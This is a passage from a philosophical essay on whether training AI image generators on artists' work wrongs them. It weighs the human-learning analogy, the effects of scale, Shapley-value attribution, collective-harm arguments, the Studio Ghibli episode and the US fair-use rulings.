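Bozenhard thinks human learning and machine learning differ in kind because people are persons and AI models are not. Human learning usually follows from someone's intentions and desires, and people are conscious of much of what they learn. They can therefore bear "inspirational responsibility" for how they use other people's work, which means we can praise or blame them for it and ask for their reasons. This applies even when they produce nothing. Someone who reads a book of misogynistic jokes might have to explain why, but nobody would ask a model to explain why it had extracted patterns from the same book.

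Bozenhard argues that creative life depends on this kind of responsibility. If artists stopped holding one another to it, they would have less reason to give credit, be original or trust their colleagues. *AI as artist* (2025) argues that current systems can't be the moral authors of what they produce, because they lack intentions and reasoning based on values.

Bozenhard wants creators to be able to answer for how they use other artists' work. An obvious reply is that the people who train and use the models can do this. A camera can't explain why someone photographed a grieving family, but the photographer can, and we don't conclude that photography is worse than drawing. Ogbogu Kalu answered for his use of Hollie Mengert's work when he explained himself to a journalist and renamed his model of her style.

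Bozenhard anticipates the reply and warns that responsibility may then be spread over so many people that there is too much of it to be useful. That can happen, since the compilers of LAION-5B, the developers who trained on it and the users who typed the prompts can each blame the others. But sharing responsibility doesn't remove it, and people do assign it for films and buildings that hundreds of people worked on.

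A better version of Bozenhard's worry is about what those people know. The student can say that the orange outline came from the harbour, and can credit the artist. The user of a large generator usually can't say whose pictures shaped the result, and experiments that removed training pictures suggest that there is often no particular picture to name. So nobody can individually credit the people whose work was used. Human artists forget many of their influences too, though they can usually name some.

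This problem gets smaller as the number of pictures falls. Anyone who adapts a generator to the harbour knows which picture they added and can credit it as easily as the student can. So the gap in what people can answer for is widest in case 5 and narrowest in case 3. We wouldn't expect that pattern if the gap came from the difference between a person and a machine.

Bozenhard admits that we still have to work out what sort of property right could follow from inspirational responsibility. It isn't obvious that any does. If the problem with generators is that nobody is responsible for the use of other people's work, we could require developers to publish their sources and name someone to handle complaints, while letting them continue training.

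### How people judge human and machine imitators

Most people seem to judge a machine's imitation more harshly than a person's. In the fullest test, *AI Artists on the Stand* (2025), Avery and Schuster gave 397 U.S. residents a story about Jessica Cassatt, a fictional painter who was becoming known. A large company wanted advertising pictures in her style. Half the participants read that it hired a freelance designer, and the other half that it used an AI art generator. In both versions, the designer or generator drew on a broad knowledge of art that included Cassatt's paintings and made ten pictures. The company used one, and Cassatt sued.

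The participants then compared one of Cassatt's pictures with the company's. The researchers used the same pictures in both versions and told everyone that copyright doesn't protect style. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 6.

| Statement | Human designer | AI generator |
|---|---|---|
| It was ethical to create the new picture | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| It was a fair business practice to use it | 2.91 | 2.05 |
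| The two pictures are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| As the original artist, I would sue | 2.50 | 3.36 |
| As a juror, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 |

Avery and Schuster ran the study in July 2023 and repeated it that October with a small business in place of the large company. The gap hardly changed. Average agreement with a finding of infringement was 1.95 for the designer and 2.77 for the generator. *The AI Penalty* (Lee and Moshirnia, 2024) reports a similar result from a simulated lawsuit. People who read that AI had generated a picture were more likely to find that it infringed copyright and less likely to accept it as fair use.

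The company used one picture in both versions of the Cassatt story, so the number of pictures doesn't explain why participants judged the generator more harshly, unless they had the wider industry in mind. Their judgment may reflect a difference in kind, but they may instead have objected because no human artist got paid for the generated picture, or because they thought it had taken much less effort.

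The human designer's average scores for ethics and fairness were also slightly below the midpoint of 3. People apparently had doubts about a company ordering pictures in a living artist's style even when a human made them, and more doubts when the company used AI.

Treating these answers as moral evidence also calls for caution, because participants found the same picture less beautiful and more similar to Cassatt's when they thought AI had made it. If that belief can change how similar two pictures seem, it can presumably also change how wrong the imitation seems. Avery and Schuster call the effect a bias but do not call it unjust.

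Knowing how a generator works may make people more critical. In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* (2026), Ionela Bara, who studies how people perceive art, describes three experiments with 100 participants each. In the first, participants saw 40 pictures that DALL-E 3 made in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of them also read a short account of how the system had learned from a large set of art images and their descriptions. Those who read it found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when someone made money or won acclaim from them, but liked them just as much. In the second experiment, hearing that some pictures had been successful didn't make informed participants more accepting. The third tested automatic associations in people who hadn't read the account, and they showed no strong tendency to see either AI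 or human art as better.

The account didn't mention copyright or consent, so participants either reacted to the description of training alone or filled in the rest from what they already knew. Nobody read a matching account of a human painter who had studied Sorolla, so the experiments don't show whether participants would have minded that too.

Other surveys ask only about machines. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that 90% of the public opposed letting companies train on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent, and 4% were in favour. Among AI practitioners, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour. The practitioners may know more about the technology, but many also earn their living from it. The question didn't mention human learners, so someone could oppose training without consent because of its scale and still accept that a model may learn from a single picture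 as a person may.

The 20 novice visual artists interviewed for *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024) disagreed about whether AI learns to paint as people do. Four thought that it learns in much the same way, by looking for patterns. Eight thought that it copies differently from people, and some of them argued that a person's work keeps the person's own thoughts even when its style overlaps with someone else's. The sample is too small to show much about artists in general.

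### If the difference were one of kind

If one of these differences did make it wrong to train a model on someone's picture, it would be just as wrong with one picture as with a million. A generator adapted to the harbour picture alone has no more freedom of thought than one trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, and is no more able to answer for itself. A company that scrapes the web would have committed the wrong many more times, but the hobbyist who adapts a model to one picture for a birthday card would have committed it too. So would the researchers who repainted photographs in the style of a living artist's picture years before anyone scraped billions of images.

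Some people will accept that, but many who reject the human-learning comparison give other reasons. According to *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025), a U.S. judge refused to compare training AI on copyrighted works with teaching children to write because AI output might dilute the market for the originals. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during training, answers the claim that training is equivalent to human learning by pointing out that developers use the data to make substitutes for the originals and could have bought licences. The student may also end up making substitutes for the harbour artist's work, but artists have always had to put up with new competitors. The judge's worry has much force only if the volume of output is large.

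Step 5 of Boyd's argument is false as it stands. Unlike a person, a model has no interests, thoughts or responsibility, and these differences matter morally. They refute the claim that a model has the same right to learn as a person, but they don't make training wrong, because the people who train and use models have all three, and we can judge what those people do.

Even when only one picture is involved, the developer differs from the student, because the developer can easily delete the harbour before training starts, while the student can't unlearn the blue planes. An artist who asks to be left out therefore has a claim on the developer that they don't have on the student, whether the developer is training an adapter on one picture or a generator on the whole web.

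## The argument that a larger number of pictures changes nothing

Few people think worse of an artist who has studied thousands of pictures (case 2) than of a student who has studied one. Defenders of image generators can similarly argue that if developers may train on one picture, they may train on hundreds of millions. Boyd lists this as a premise of the human-learning comparison, and there are four separate arguments for it. These arguments give good reason to think that a large training set isn't wrong merely because it is large, but they don't show that a developer owes nothing to the people who made the pictures.

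### A million harmless uses

Suppose a developer wrongs nobody by training on the picture of the harbour at night, and then adds a stranger's painting of a horse. This doesn't wrong the harbour artist, whose picture the developer is using exactly as before, or the horse painter, who is now in the same position. We can repeat this step as often as we like, so training on hundreds of millions of pictures wrongs nobody either.

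This argument is hard to answer because a wrong normally has a victim. Anyone who accepts training on the small set but rejects training on the large one should be able to say who is wronged in the second case. It is hard to see how the harbour artist's complaint could depend on what the developer did with someone else's picture of a horse.

The essay *Copyright & AI* supports the argument with an 1813 letter by Thomas Jefferson. He wrote that someone who learns an idea from him takes nothing away, just as "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me". Jefferson was writing about ideas, and a developer copies whole pictures, but the owners still have their pictures afterwards, however many the developer uses.

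The reasoning fails, though, if adding a picture can change the effect of using the others. For example, one visitor who picks a flower in a public meadow does no noticeable harm, but if ten thousand visitors do it, the meadow is bare. Similarly, you would learn little about a man from seeing him once outside a chemist's shop, but a full record of his movements for a month would show which doctor he sees and where he spends his nights.

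Training differs from picking flowers because it doesn't use up the pictures. Paid work for illustrators, for example, might run out, but that depends more directly on how many pictures people generate than on how many the developer used for training.

The record of movements is a closer match in one respect. It is intrusive because all the sightings are of the same man, just as training can use a large number of works by the same artist. Verma and colleagues found that a generator could imitate an artist by name once it had trained on a few hundred of the artist's pictures, though no single picture would have been enough. An illustrator can therefore consistently accept the use of one picture and object to the use of five hundred. But training on one picture by each of a million artists is more like recording one sighting each of a million people, which would tell a town planner how crowds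 move and almost nothing about anyone in them.

Training on the whole collection also lets a model produce almost any picture on request, which training on a single picture could not. Any harms that appear only in the total probably come from this ability. *Copyright & AI* takes the effects of scale seriously in news publishing, where companies have long complained about websites that paraphrase their articles. The essay warns that AI could do this on a scale that chokes off newspapers' revenue. It doesn't have the same worry about artists, and argues that competition from imitators pushes them to invent new styles.

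If each use wrongs the owner even slightly, hundreds of millions of uses may add up to a serious wrong. If a fair price for training on a picture were one cent, few owners would bother to collect it, but a developer who used all 2.32 billion English image-text pairs in LAION-5B without paying would owe about $23 million.

### Small shares of a large total

A defender can also argue that a larger training set is an improvement because each picture in it has less influence on a new one. By this reasoning, the generator in case 5 is further from copying than an adapter trained on one painter's work.

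The experiments that removed training pictures support this. An earlier paper on that method, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), describes a generator trained on 59,984 handwritten digits whose pixels were all either black or white. Dai and Gifford divided the digits into 190 batches and regenerated each output with one batch left out at a time. For 14 of 3,731 outputs, no pixel changed, whichever batch they left out. They call such outputs "unattributable" because no single batch was needed to produce them. Exact matches were rare and are unlikely in colour, but from the trend across their generators they estimated that with 100 million training pictures, removing any one source would make no visible difference.

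But small shares can add up to a large total. Someone who owes a dollar each to a million people is a million dollars in debt. Suppose a generator depended equally on 500 million pictures, and its developer set aside $100 million a year for their owners. An illustrator with forty pictures would get $8 a year, which is hardly worth claiming, but the developer would still be paying $100 million.

The comparison with debt is imperfect because a lender has to do without the money, while an artist still has the picture. The developer's total benefit from other people's work is large, but we don't always owe something for a benefit. The student, for example, owes the harbour artist no money for the orange outline. So the large total doesn't prove that the developer owes anything, but if there is a debt, dividing it among more artists doesn't reduce it.

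The argument also has an odd consequence if we apply it to every complaint, because a developer could then reduce what it owes each artist by scraping more pictures from other artists without asking them either. The extra pictures would help an artist who is worried about being copied, but an artist who objects to not having been asked would have the same objection as before, and more artists would share it.

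Equal shares are also only an average, as is the figure of six bytes of weights per picture. If someone requests a picture in Van Gogh's style, the result presumably depends far more on his paintings than on a photograph of a toaster. The small-shares argument is most convincing for outputs that draw on what very many pictures have in common, and weakest when a user asks for one artist's style.

### When removing a picture changes nothing

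A stronger version of the argument is that the harbour picture made no difference to the generator. If the developer had left it out, nobody could have told the resulting generator from the actual one.

Removing any one picture from the training set probably makes little difference to a generator in most cases, and the same is probably true of even large random selections. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, trained a generator on about 100,000 captioned photographs and used it to produce 110 pictures. They then removed some of the photographs, trained the model again and measured how much worse it was at removing noise from each of those pictures. Its error rose by 0.0035 when they removed 500 photographs at random, and by the same amount when they removed 4,000, presumably because any retraining changes a model slightly.

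The result was different when they removed the photographs that, according to their best tracing method, had influenced a picture most. Removing the top 500 raised the error by 0.0058, and removing the top 4,000 raised it by 0.0107. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in the pictures themselves, reported in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*. Their retrained models produced nearly the same pictures from the same noise after random removals, but the composition, style or content visibly changed after they removed equally many influential images. They adapted the test from *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026), in which a single round could remove up to 40% of the training set.

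A group of pictures can make a clear difference even if no single picture does. The "no difference" argument considers only the effect of removing one picture while all the others stay in place. If we apply it to each picture in turn, we must conclude that none of them contributed anything, although a generator trained on no pictures can't produce images.

A small example shows where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose a hundred artists each contribute one picture to a training set, and the model is worth 100 if at least 80 of the pictures are present and nothing otherwise. (Real models improve gradually, but a sharp threshold keeps the arithmetic simple.) Removing any one picture leaves 99, so the model is still worth 100. If we measure contributions by removing one picture at a time, every artist scores zero, and the scores add up to zero even though the model is worth 100.

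The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the credit differently. Imagine that the pictures arrive one at a time in a random order, and credit each with however much the model's value rises when it arrives. A picture's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = the average over all orders of v(S and i) − v(S)

Here S is the set of pictures that arrived before picture i, and v is the value of a model trained on a given set. In the example, the value rises only once in any order, when the 80th picture arrives and takes it from 0 to 100. Each picture is 80th in one of every hundred orders, so its Shapley value is 100 × 1/100 = 1. The hundred values add up to 100, the value of the model trained on all the pictures.

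Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose using the Shapley value to divide a generator's revenue among copyright owners. They point out that it is the only rule that distributes the whole value, gives equal credit for equal contributions, gives no credit to anyone who never adds anything, and adds up correctly when we combine two separate calculations. Measuring contributions by removing one source at a time can fail badly when owners hold the same material. If two websites each supply a copy of the same picture, removing either copy changes almost nothing, so both may score zero even if the model needed one of them.

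### Credit and rights

The example shows that a picture can contribute something even if removing it would change nothing. It also shows how power can depend on acting together. No single artist could stop the developer by refusing, but any 21 of them could if they all refused.

The Shapley values don't show that the artists have a right to be paid or asked. They would be the same if half the artists had donated their pictures and the developer had taken the rest against their owners' wishes. People can also contribute a great deal without having a claim, as the harbour artist did to the student's picture of the railway station.

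Someone can also have a right without having contributed anything. If a stranger walks through your garden every night and leaves no trace, you can still tell them to stop. Similarly, an artist who thinks the developer needed permission to copy the harbour picture can object even if the generator would have been just as good without the picture.

Even the division of credit depends on whom we include. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest counting the developer as one more contributor, without whom the pictures produce nothing. In the example, the developer then gets about 20.8 and each picture about 0.79. If any 20 of the pictures had been enough, the developer would get about 80.2 and each picture only 0.2. The developer gets more of the credit when the pictures are easier to replace. That may be a sensible way to split revenue, but it won't satisfy artists who think they should have been able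 to refuse.

### Tracing an output to its training pictures

To calculate Shapley values exactly, a developer would need to know the value of a model trained on each combination of pictures. A hundred pictures have about 10³⁰ combinations. Wang, Deng and colleagues made the calculation manageable by dividing the credit among a few owners. They trained a model on art from the WikiArt website, leaving out Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and then fine-tuned it on different combinations of those four painters' work, of which there are only 16. They based each model's value on how likely it was to generate a given picture. The painter whose style the picture was in received the largest share of the credit.

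They also tested logos belonging to Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. When they asked for a Coca-Cola logo, which none of the four had supplied, the shares came out nearly equal. They regard this as reasonable, but because the shares always add up to the whole, four companies with no particular connection to the picture would split the payment. They expect the method to suit a handful of large owners. A small owner's share would be tiny and unreliable, and a dishonest owner could try to increase their share by submitting copies.

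Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues try to trace an output to individual training pictures without retraining the model for each one. They adjust the finished model so that it gets worse at producing the output, then check which training pictures it has also got worse at producing. Those pictures probably influenced the output most. This took over two hours for each output, so they trained a second model to predict how the pictures would rank by influence. The prediction takes about a fiftieth of a second, compared with 21.5 seconds to generate the output itself.

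They also applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Retraining that model would have cost too much, so they could only check whether the fast ranking agreed with the slow one, using 100,000 likely candidates for each output, drawn from a collection of 400 million. The fast method also gives only the order of the pictures. The top picture might account for a tenth of the output or a millionth, and we would need to know its share to judge the small-shares argument.

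Liu and colleagues instead add the same noise to the generated picture and to each training picture, and compare which of the model's weights matter most for each. If the same weights matter for both, removing the training picture would probably change the output. They tested this on a collection of artworks by removing the highest-ranked pictures and retraining the model. An output after this removal had changed more than one after a random removal about 89% of the time. A faster version works in milliseconds, but it has to be trained separately for each generator. They warn that the scores alone don't establish copying or a right to payment.

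An artist may care more about the influence of a whole body of work than about single pictures. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, point out that we generally can't measure that influence by adding up the effects of the individual pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 60 artistic styles, then trained versions that each left out one of 16 styles, to see which omission mattered most for each of 320 outputs. Their method, which makes a finished model forget a style instead of retraining it, identified the same style as the retraining test 45.6% of the time. Choosing the style that looked most similar matched the test 33.8% of the time, and a method designed for single pictures matched it 4.7% of the time, no better than guessing.

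Conversely, Dai and Gifford found outputs that closely resembled a training picture but hardly changed when they removed that picture. An artist who recognises their work in a generated picture may be right, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the generated picture came from their work.

*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that in music generators, the same few training works rank as the most influential for almost any output. A scheme that based payment on these influence rankings might pay the same few people almost every time.

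Tracing is much easier when a user supplies the artist's work. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), also about music, distinguishes a record of what went into a particular generation from estimates of influence and searches for similar works. For pictures, such a record would list any reference pictures the user attached and any adapters they loaded. Researchers used the same idea to test tracing methods in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023). They adapted more than 11,000 models, each to a small set of pictures in one style (about seven on average), so they knew in advance which pictures a good method should find.

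Developers can currently estimate shares for a few large owners and can often tell which pictures mattered most in a small research model. Nobody has shown how to measure one picture's share in a commercial generator's output. A developer could still publish a list of the works it trained on, and *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* suggests that payment for training on them could be considered separately from their influence on particular outputs.

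### Studying more art

We usually think better of artists who have studied many others. A painter who knows only one teacher's work tends to repeat it, while one who has looked closely at thousands of pictures has more to combine. By the same reasoning, a generator trained on hundreds of millions of pictures should bother us less than an adapter trained on forty pictures by one painter.

As the experiments with celebrities' faces showed, larger training sets can make models more original, which benefits anyone whose picture a model might otherwise have copied.

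But we admire the painter who has studied so much art partly for the years of attention it took, whereas a developer can add another hundred million pictures without anyone looking at them.

When we admire the painter, we also assume that they came by the pictures fairly. We may be impressed by someone who has read ten thousand books, but if we learn that they stole the books, we don't think better of them for having stolen ten thousand instead of one. We can't tell from the breadth of a training set whether the developer needed permission. If permission wasn't needed, the painter's example suggests that using more pictures is no worse in itself, but a developer that did need permission should have asked more people if it used more pictures.

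## The argument that the total can wrong artists when no single use does

Many uses that are individually harmless can together wrong artists. With image generators, though, most of the harm comes from the number of pictures people make with them. The number of training images matters mainly because it makes this output possible.

Artists often treat the number of training images as the central issue. In a *60 Minutes* interview quoted in Bonner's *CHANGING THE CONVERSATION ON ART + AI* (2026), the artist Molly Crabapple said that an art heist usually means one, two or three paintings taken from a museum, whereas AI companies "stole billions and billions of images". But a billion uses are a bigger theft than one only if a single use is already theft. Anyone who thinks it isn't, but still objects to a billion uses, has to identify a harm that appears only in the total. Goetze and Shoemaker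 disagree about whether training is theft, but both describe such a harm.

### Enough, and as good

Goetze's labour argument ran into the dilemma that if developers steal when they use artists' work, so does the student with the harbour picture. One of Goetze's replies in *AI Art is Theft* draws on a limit that Locke placed on property. Locke thought people could claim land by working on it, but only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Drinking from a river injures nobody because plenty of water is left, but fencing off the only spring in a valley injures the neighbours, however hard it was to build the fence.

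Training doesn't use up pictures, so Goetze concedes that Locke's condition doesn't apply directly and extends it from materials to opportunities. The political philosopher John Rawls held that a society also has to share out liberty, opportunity, income, wealth and the "bases of self-respect", and that it should do so equally unless an unequal division helps those who have least. Goetze thinks image generators fail this test and don't leave enough for others, "by suffocating the competition". They take paid work from people who are already badly off in the art economy, such as low-paid animators in East Asia, while large technology companies gain. The student passes the test, because one more person who can draw flat blue planes leaves plenty of work for everyone else.

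Goetze adds that the injustice would remain even if developers paid royalties, because it comes from the speed and scale of the tools. The complaint therefore doesn't depend on whether artists gave permission. Other artists would lose just as many commissions to an equally good generator trained only on the work of willing, well-paid artists.

It is hard to say how much opportunity counts as a fair share. Locke's condition limits what people may take from a common stock, but the chance to illustrate a magazine cover isn't held in common. An illustrator who wins that job leaves others with less opportunity, as every competitor does. Goetze's argument therefore needs a point at which competition becomes suffocation, but Goetze doesn't give one.

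Rawls's principles also fit this argument poorly. He designed them for a society's main institutions, and by the least advantaged he meant the worst off in the whole society, not in one trade. Some illustrators are better off than many of the people who now make free pictures for a child's bedroom wall or a market stall. Rawls's principles therefore give governments a reason to support artists who lose their living, through taxes or arts funding, but they don't clearly rule out training a model.

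Goetze also makes an argument in which the number of artists ignored matters, whatever the model produces. If one developer forgets to ask one artist, the artist can attribute it to carelessness. If developers routinely ask nobody, artists may reasonably conclude that the whole industry thinks their wishes don't count, and Goetze holds that people's self-respect depends partly on the respect others show them. This explains why artists who have lost no work can still feel humiliated. But the argument works only if developers should have asked, since artists don't feel slighted when students look at their pictures without asking.

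### An invasive species

Shoemaker accepts much of this worry but rejects the word "theft". He compares art to an ecosystem in which new artists are like native plants. They grow in soil that earlier plants made and compete with those plants for light, but they also add to the soil. Each artist can take on only so much work, in a fairly narrow range, so there is room for others. An image generator is more like an invasive species. His worry is that it may spread until the native plants can't survive, not that it grows in soil it didn't make, since native plants do that too.

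On this account, the generator and the student use earlier art in the same way and differ only in their effect on other artists. That is why Shoemaker denies that the generator's use is theft. A thief wrongs the owner even if the owner's business doesn't suffer, whereas David Davidson would have no complaint of this kind if Midjourney had few users. Shoemaker prefers a large increase in public funding for the arts to stronger copyright. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, similarly counts the displacement of creative workers among the harms of generative AI but argues that copyright is the wrong tool for dealing with them.

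Suppose a town has ten illustrators, and its businesses commission 100 pictures a month, ten from each. If a newcomer arrives who can also make ten a month, the original illustrators still get nine each. If the businesses instead use a generator for 80 of the pictures, the illustrators get two each. The generator makes it impossible for them to earn a living and the newcomer does not, even if both learned from the same pictures.

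Now suppose that a hundred human illustrators move to the town instead. Each illustrator would get fewer than one commission a month, which is worse than with the generator. The original ten would be ruined, but hardly anyone would say that the newcomers had robbed them. So many new competitors, human or machine, can do this kind of damage, and Shoemaker seems right that it isn't theft. The difference in practice is that a hundred illustrators rarely arrive at once, and they would leave when the work ran out.

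The comparison with plants also suggests a loss to everyone, not only to artists. If few people can afford to spend years learning to draw, there will be fewer new styles for anyone, including future developers, to enjoy or learn from. That would give the public a reason to protect illustration, as it protects meadows, but an individual illustrator couldn't claim the loss as a personal injury.

### More pictures than anyone could look at

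Some people object to the amount that a developer can feed into a model, as well as to the damage done by its output. A person sees only a small part of what others have drawn, while a model can train on a sizeable share of the public web, so artists and generators don't compete on equal terms.

We can test this by imagining a model that has trained on a billion pictures but works at a painter's pace, finishing one picture a week for one client at a time. Artists would face a formidable new rival, but only one. Artists from small towns already compete with artists who grew up next door to the Louvre, and few people would call that unfair enough to forbid. Conversely, a fast generator could do a great deal of damage with a much smaller training set, so, as CommonCanvas suggests, a developer could train on far fewer images without giving illustrators much relief.

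Another argument is that people can form a rich idea of something from a few examples, so if a model needs an enormous number, it may learn only something shallow from each. Recombining shallow features would then be closer to plagiarism than to what the student does. In a related claim, the artists who sued Stability AI in 2023 described its generator as a collage tool that could only blend its training pictures. Their complaint said it struggled to draw a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream because hardly any training picture would combine all three. Today's generators draw scenes like that easily.

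It is doubtful anyway that shallow learning leads to plagiarism. The experiments with celebrities' faces showed that models copy most when they train on few pictures and take a lot from each.

The need for so much data shows how much a developer depends on other people. The student could have learned about outlines from another picture or from a teacher. Nobody could have built Stable Diffusion without the work of a very large number of people, although no particular person's work was necessary. That dependence matters when the people a developer relied on are also the people who lose work.

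### Harms too small to notice

Someone who uses a generator to make a single poster can say that no illustrator will notice the difference. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that is an excuse. In 1975, Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a hundred beans for lunch. In the first raid, each bandit takes one person's lunch. By the next raid, the bandits have become unwilling to harm anyone, so each takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits still take all the food.

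Derek Parfit gave the best-known version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, wired to a machine with a switch. Each torturer turns the switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

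Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that these "harmless torturers" do nothing wrong. He argued that an act can be wrong because of effects nobody can perceive. He also argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Shelly Kagan tried to do without the second idea in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011). He argued that in cases like these some individual acts do make a difference, although we usually can't tell which. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers who buy one change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore

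1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

which is the same as if the butcher ordered them singly. The reasoning carries over to illustration. If an agency drops a freelancer whenever its clients have replaced 50 commissions with generated pictures, a client who replaces one has a 1 in 50 chance of causing the loss of 50 commissions' worth of work. On average, that is one commission.

Kagan thought the torture case works the same way. The victim feels nothing at the start and is in agony by the end. If we asked the victim after every turn whether it hurt more than at the start, the answer would have to change from no to yes at some point. At least one turn must therefore make a perceptible difference, and each torturer risks making that turn.

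Julia Nefsky replied in "Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm" (2011) that the victim's answer could change without any real change in how bad the pain is. Pain may have no sharp boundaries, just as no single hair separates a full head of hair from baldness. Neighbouring settings may then not differ in any way that matters, even though the first and last differ enormously, which would leave Kagan's calculation without the trigger it depends on. Nefsky has since argued that an act can help to bring something about even if it makes no difference alone, and that this can be a reason for or against it.

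Harms to artists probably include both kinds. Kagan's calculation works well for a lost commission, which is a definite event. It is less suited to the way a style gradually stops reminding people of the artist who developed it, because no single picture marks the change. In either case, a user can't dismiss the harm just by saying that one more picture won't matter.

But in all these examples the total is plainly wrong, because bandits mustn't take people's food and nobody may torture anyone. Suppose instead that a thousand people each start going to a new café, and the old one closes. No single customer's choice makes a noticeable difference to the old café's owner. Together they ruin the business, but they don't wrong the owner, who had no right to keep them as customers. Parfit and Kagan show that smallness is a poor defence against a charge of contributing to a wrong, but not that artists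 who lose customers have been wronged.

### One developer and many users

At best, only people who each do a little can claim that what they did was too small to count. A developer who trains a generator on 500 million pictures is more like a single bandit who takes every bean in the village, one at a time, than like a bandit who takes only a few. We wouldn't excuse the bandit who took them all on the grounds that each bean was too small to count.

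This also exposes a weakness in the argument from adding one harmless picture at a time. In practice, a developer decides whether to train on a whole collection, but the argument has us judge hundreds of millions of separate choices, each with the other pictures already in place. The developer can compare what will happen if it trains and releases the model with what will happen if it doesn't, and it is responsible for the whole difference, good and bad.

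A company may argue that if it held back, its rivals would train on the same pictures and artists would lose the same work. That may be true, and it would make one company's restraint less useful. But this excuse is much weaker than the user's, because each company knowingly makes a large contribution. A burglar isn't innocent because another burglar would have robbed the same house, so if releasing such a tool wrongs artists, a developer can't defend itself by pointing to its competitors.

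Responsibility also differs between training images and generated images. The developer chooses the training images, usually without involving the people who later use the model. Users choose what to generate and whether to publish or sell it. But the developer sets the price, decides which requests to refuse, can limit how many images each person makes, and is the only one who can see the total across all users.

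### Studio Ghibli, March 2025

The clearest example of a small body of work being imitated on a huge scale followed OpenAI's release of a new image generator in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Within a day or so, people were posting photographs of their families, pets and favourite memes redrawn in the soft, hand-painted style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. OpenAI reported that more than 130 million people made over 700 million pictures with the tool in its first week.

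That is only about five pictures per person, which a keen fan could have drawn by hand in a week or two. OpenAI's figure covers pictures of every kind, and the company didn't say how many imitated Ghibli. But even if only one in a hundred did, the total would be 7 million, which would take an artist who finished one picture a day about 19,000 years.

OpenAI hasn't published the training set, so nobody outside the company knows how many Ghibli images were in it. But the studio has made only about two dozen feature films, so the look came from a small body of work compared with everything a large generator trains on. The episode was unusual because so many people could suddenly produce one studio's style, not because of how many artists' pictures went into the model.

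The harm this did is less clear. Very few people would otherwise have paid an illustrator to redraw their cat, and none could have commissioned Studio Ghibli, so most of these pictures replaced no paid work. David Davidson's complaint about control fits better than a complaint about lost income. That same week, the White House posted a Ghibli-style picture of a weeping woman being arrested by an immigration officer. Pictures like that, along with millions of others on subjects from weddings to war, might make the style look like a phone filter. That would be a real loss to the people who spent decades developing it, though it is hard to measure and might fade as users move on to other styles.

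OpenAI said at the time that it refused requests to imitate individual living artists but allowed "broader studio styles". The distinction makes some sense, since hundreds of people contribute to a studio's look and no one of them owns it. But Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Ghibli and directed most of its best-known films, was alive and still closely identified with the style. The rule did not protect him, though he was the living artist whose style users most wanted and it covered illustrators few of them had heard of.

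The episode also showed that a developer can control how many pictures people make. Two days after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced temporary limits because demand was overloading the company's chips. OpenAI could also have limited pictures in one studio's style for that studio's sake.

### What judges said about schoolchildren

American judges have discussed the same question in cases about text, and their reasoning is useful here because they had to say exactly what difference scale makes. They have to decide whether copying is "fair use", which the law allows without permission. Sookman (2025), in *ai training copyright infringement and fair use thomson reuters v ross*, lists the four factors they consider: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's value or market. The first and last usually count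 most.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, authors objected that Anthropic had trained its Claude models on their books. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, though he ruled against Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies. The authors had warned of a flood of competing works, and Alsup replied that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to one. In his view, copyright law doesn't protect authors from that sort of competition.

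Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison. He wrote that teaching children to write is not remotely like making a product with which one person can generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. Chhabria thought that market dilution by these competing works would make training unlawful in many cases, but he ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had offered almost no evidence of it. He also expected dilution to affect some authors more than others. Generated novels might hardly reduce Agatha Christie's sales, but they could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

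The judges disagreed about output, but neither thought that training became unfair merely because a company used a very large number of books. Chhabria is surely right that a language model can affect the market much more than a class of schoolchildren can. But the size of the effect can't be the whole explanation of how authors might be wronged. If a country improved its schools so much that it produced ten million excellent new novelists, established authors would lose many of their readers, and we still wouldn't say that the schools had wronged them.

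One difference is that the ten million novelists would be people, whose chances in life had improved. If a few companies and their customers replace the established authors instead, those authors' opportunities may disappear rather than pass to other people, which is Goetze's point about who gains. Chhabria's reason was more closely tied to the law. American copyright exists to encourage people to create, so a use that removes the incentive to write defeats its purpose. Someone who thinks artists' rights have a different basis, as Kant did about authors' rights, needn't give the incentive the same weight.

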